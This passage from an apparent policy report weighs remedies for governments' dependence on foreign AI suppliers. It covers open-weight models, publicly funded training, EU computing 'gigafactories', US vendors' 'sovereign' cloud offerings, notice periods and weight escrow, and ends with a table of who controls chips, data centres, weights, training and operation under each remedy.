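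Baker also warns governments about adopting models that others developed behind closed doors, as many Chinese open-weight models are. A government can run such a model on its own servers and may legally fork it, but its staff will not have learned how to build the next one. Baker therefore wants governments to have an exit plan for every such model they adopt. A government could follow this sensible advice by saving the weights and testing a second model on the same work.

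Baker's evidence comes mostly from experience with software, and Baker acknowledges that AI differs in the capital and hardware it needs. The report does not settle how a public-benefit project could pay for frontier training.

Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares closed AI to a rented home whose landlord can change the terms at any time. Mozilla concedes that closed models are winning because they are easier to use. A developer can build a working prototype in minutes with one supplier, while the open equivalents are scattered across dozens of projects that don't fit together well. Mozilla is therefore building any-suite, a set of tools to connect them. It is also building a marketplace for properly licensed training data, investing in open source AI companies and funding researchers.

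Mozilla's survey of developers supports this diagnosis, since more of them blamed infrastructure costs, security and maintenance than blamed the quality of open models. Firefox, Mozilla's favourite precedent, supports it less well. It helped cut Internet Explorer's share of the browser market from 95% to 55% in a few years. But Baker adds that Google then launched Chrome, promoted it on its own heavily visited pages and made it the default on Android phones, and Firefox's share is small today. Building a good open alternative did not give Mozilla a lasting way to reach users. Better tools also would not give anyone ownership of the computers, which Mozilla itself calls "the choke point".

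After the June shutdown, Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, called for a coalition of "middle powers", such as Canada and the EU countries, to build AI on open source. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, argues for the digital rights group Access Now that openness is a path to long-term independence that gives people more agency over AI. The emphasis on people matters because a government could completely control a model and use it on citizens who have no more say in it than they have in ChatGPT. Citizens would gain some control only if the government also published the model, as the public code campaign asks it to do with programs.

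### Public models and public computers

Apertus, the Swiss model that outsiders can check unusually closely, is the best example of publicly funded training. Anyone can host it, and no company can withdraw it. It is small by current standards. The larger version has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

OpenEuroLLM is a larger partnership of about twenty European universities, companies and computing centres that aims to train open models that work in all of the EU's official languages. It started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million for three years. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 alone, more than a hundred times as much. The comparison slightly understates OpenEuroLLM's resources, because public supercomputing centres give it machine time on top of its budget, but that could not close the gap.

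No public programme has matched the leading laboratories' spending, and none is likely to match their best models. This is a decisive objection to building a public rival to Fable 5, but it matters less if a government only wants a good model that nobody can take away. On Epoch AI's figures, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million in rented chips, a fraction of OpenEuroLLM's budget. Experienced staff, data and the many experiments that come before the final run are harder to buy. If Anthropic's accusations are right, Moonshot also saved money by training on Claude's answers, which a public programme could hardly do.

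Governments can also provide computers and let others do the training. The EU has set up 19 "AI Factories", publicly supported centres that offer researchers and small companies free or cheap computing time. It also plans "gigafactories", each with the equivalent of at least 75,000 advanced chips. The final training run of Kimi K2.5 took roughly 4 million chip-hours, so one gigafactory could repeat it in a little over two days. In June the Commission said it was about to launch a call for tenders for the gigafactories.

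The value of public computers will depend on who gets to use them and whether those users publish their models. A company could train a closed model on a public computer and leave its customers as dependent as before, which is why Baker wants to reserve computing time for open projects.

Two other objections concern waste. Quartz argues that Amazon and Microsoft can deliver computing capacity faster and more cheaply than a government building from scratch, partly because they can bargain harder with Nvidia. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) warns that countries may duplicate one another's investments or build facilities nobody needs, and recommends alliances instead. Free software avoided this waste because everyone could use the same kernel. Several countries could likewise pay for one open model and each adapt it to their own languages.

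### "Sovereign" AI from American companies

American companies have responded to these worries by selling "sovereign" versions of their products. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on sovereign cloud services would rise by 35.6% in 2026, according to CIO Dive.

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief. They searched public announcements and counted only projects that the companies explicitly presented as sovereign. They counted an Nvidia data centre only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory", and found such projects in 25 countries. They also found 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments. They reviewed smaller companies less systematically.

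They concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. Nvidia offers countries a complete set of chips, software and open-weight models that they can run themselves, but code written for Nvidia's chips is expensive to move to another maker's. OpenAI adapts its models to a country's language and can keep data inside its borders, but its partners can't inspect or change the underlying models. OpenAI can also change its plans, and by July it had shelved a large data centre project in Britain that was part of the British government's hopes for sovereign AI.

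The cloud companies sell three kinds of service, which differ a good deal in how much control they hand over. In the most basic, the American company runs the servers but keeps the data in the customer's region and may let the customer hold the encryption keys. In the second, a local company runs the service with American technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, does this with Google's software. The strictest kind is a separate system, sometimes with no internet connection, that local staff run on the customer's premises. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how separate some of these systems are.

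Their method shows what companies advertise and how they have structured it, but not what would happen if the US government ordered a company to stop, because the researchers neither examined contracts nor tested a cut-off. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers advises Google. Their conclusion is unwelcome to those companies, so the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

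The strictest kind of service would probably keep working for a while after an order, since the software is already on the customer's machines. Much like BitKeeper's users in 2005, the customer would have a program that still ran but would get no more updates.

### Notice, continuity and a copy in safe hands

A customer who can't avoid dependence can try to limit it by contract. The simplest protection is a notice period, but OpenAI's promise of six months' notice to business customers has an exception for safety and compliance, which would cover a government order.

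Microsoft and AWS have both pledged to sue if ordered to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues treat this as an admission that the companies' sovereign products remain within reach of American law. A Microsoft executive had similarly testified to the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. A lawsuit would also be slow. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, and a supplier that sued would probably have had to do the same unless a judge suspended the order that evening.

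The strongest contract puts a copy beyond the supplier's control. Businesses have long done this with software through escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company that releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments something similar. It said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend its services.

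An escrow agreement for a closed model would have to cover the weights and the program that runs them, and the customer would need suitable computers ready. It would work well if the model's maker went out of business, a case that Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights does not cover. It would work much less well against an export order, because sending weights to a foreign customer is the clearest kind of export, and the same order could forbid the neutral company holding the weights to release them. Model makers also have a good reason to refuse, because each extra copy could be stolen.

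### Who would control each layer

The table shows who would control each part of the system if a European government tried each remedy, assuming the buying rules cover model weights as well as software.

| Remedy | Chips | Data centre | Weights | Training | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying rules that favour open systems | Foreign chipmaker | Government, or a host it can replace | Government has a copy | Outside developer | Government, or a host it can replace |
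| Public training of an open model | Foreign chipmaker | Public computing centre | Anyone can have a copy | Public body | Anyone who hosts it |
| Public computing power | Foreign chipmaker | Public body and private partners | Depends on the model | Whoever gets time on the machines | Whoever gets time on the machines |
| Sovereign cloud run by a US vendor | Foreign chipmaker | US vendor | US vendor, unless the customer brings an open model | Outside developer | US vendor |
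| US technology run by a local partner | Foreign chipmaker | Local partner | As above | Outside developer | Local partner, with US software |
| Disconnected system | Foreign chipmaker | Government | Copy on site, under the maker's licence | Outside developer | Local staff |
| Notice or a promise to sue | Supplier's choice | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, until it stops |
| Copy held in escrow | Foreign chipmaker | Government has to find one | Third party, then government | Supplier | Government, after release |

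None of these remedies gives a European government control of the chips. The Commission wants a European factory for advanced chips, but hopes for pilot production only between 2030 and 2033. Dependence on chip suppliers is milder than dependence on a hosted model, because chips that a government already owns keep working if the supplier stops selling to it. The government would lose access to repairs and replacements, and its machines would slowly become outdated.

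The evidence is strongest for the remedies that came from free software. MariaDB and Valkey show that foundations can maintain a program outside its owner's control, and Schleswig-Holstein shows that a government can change its software purchasing at a reasonable cost. For AI, the best supported step is to require that a public service can run on an open-weight model from more than one host, since companies already compete to sell access to the same weights. Apertus shows that public bodies can train and publish a model, but it doesn't show that many people will choose to use it.

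Disconnected systems could plausibly protect governments, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies that sell them. The gigafactories are still plans, and escrow has little or no track record with frontier models. A government could test its protection before a crisis by switching off its main model for a day and seeing which services keep running.
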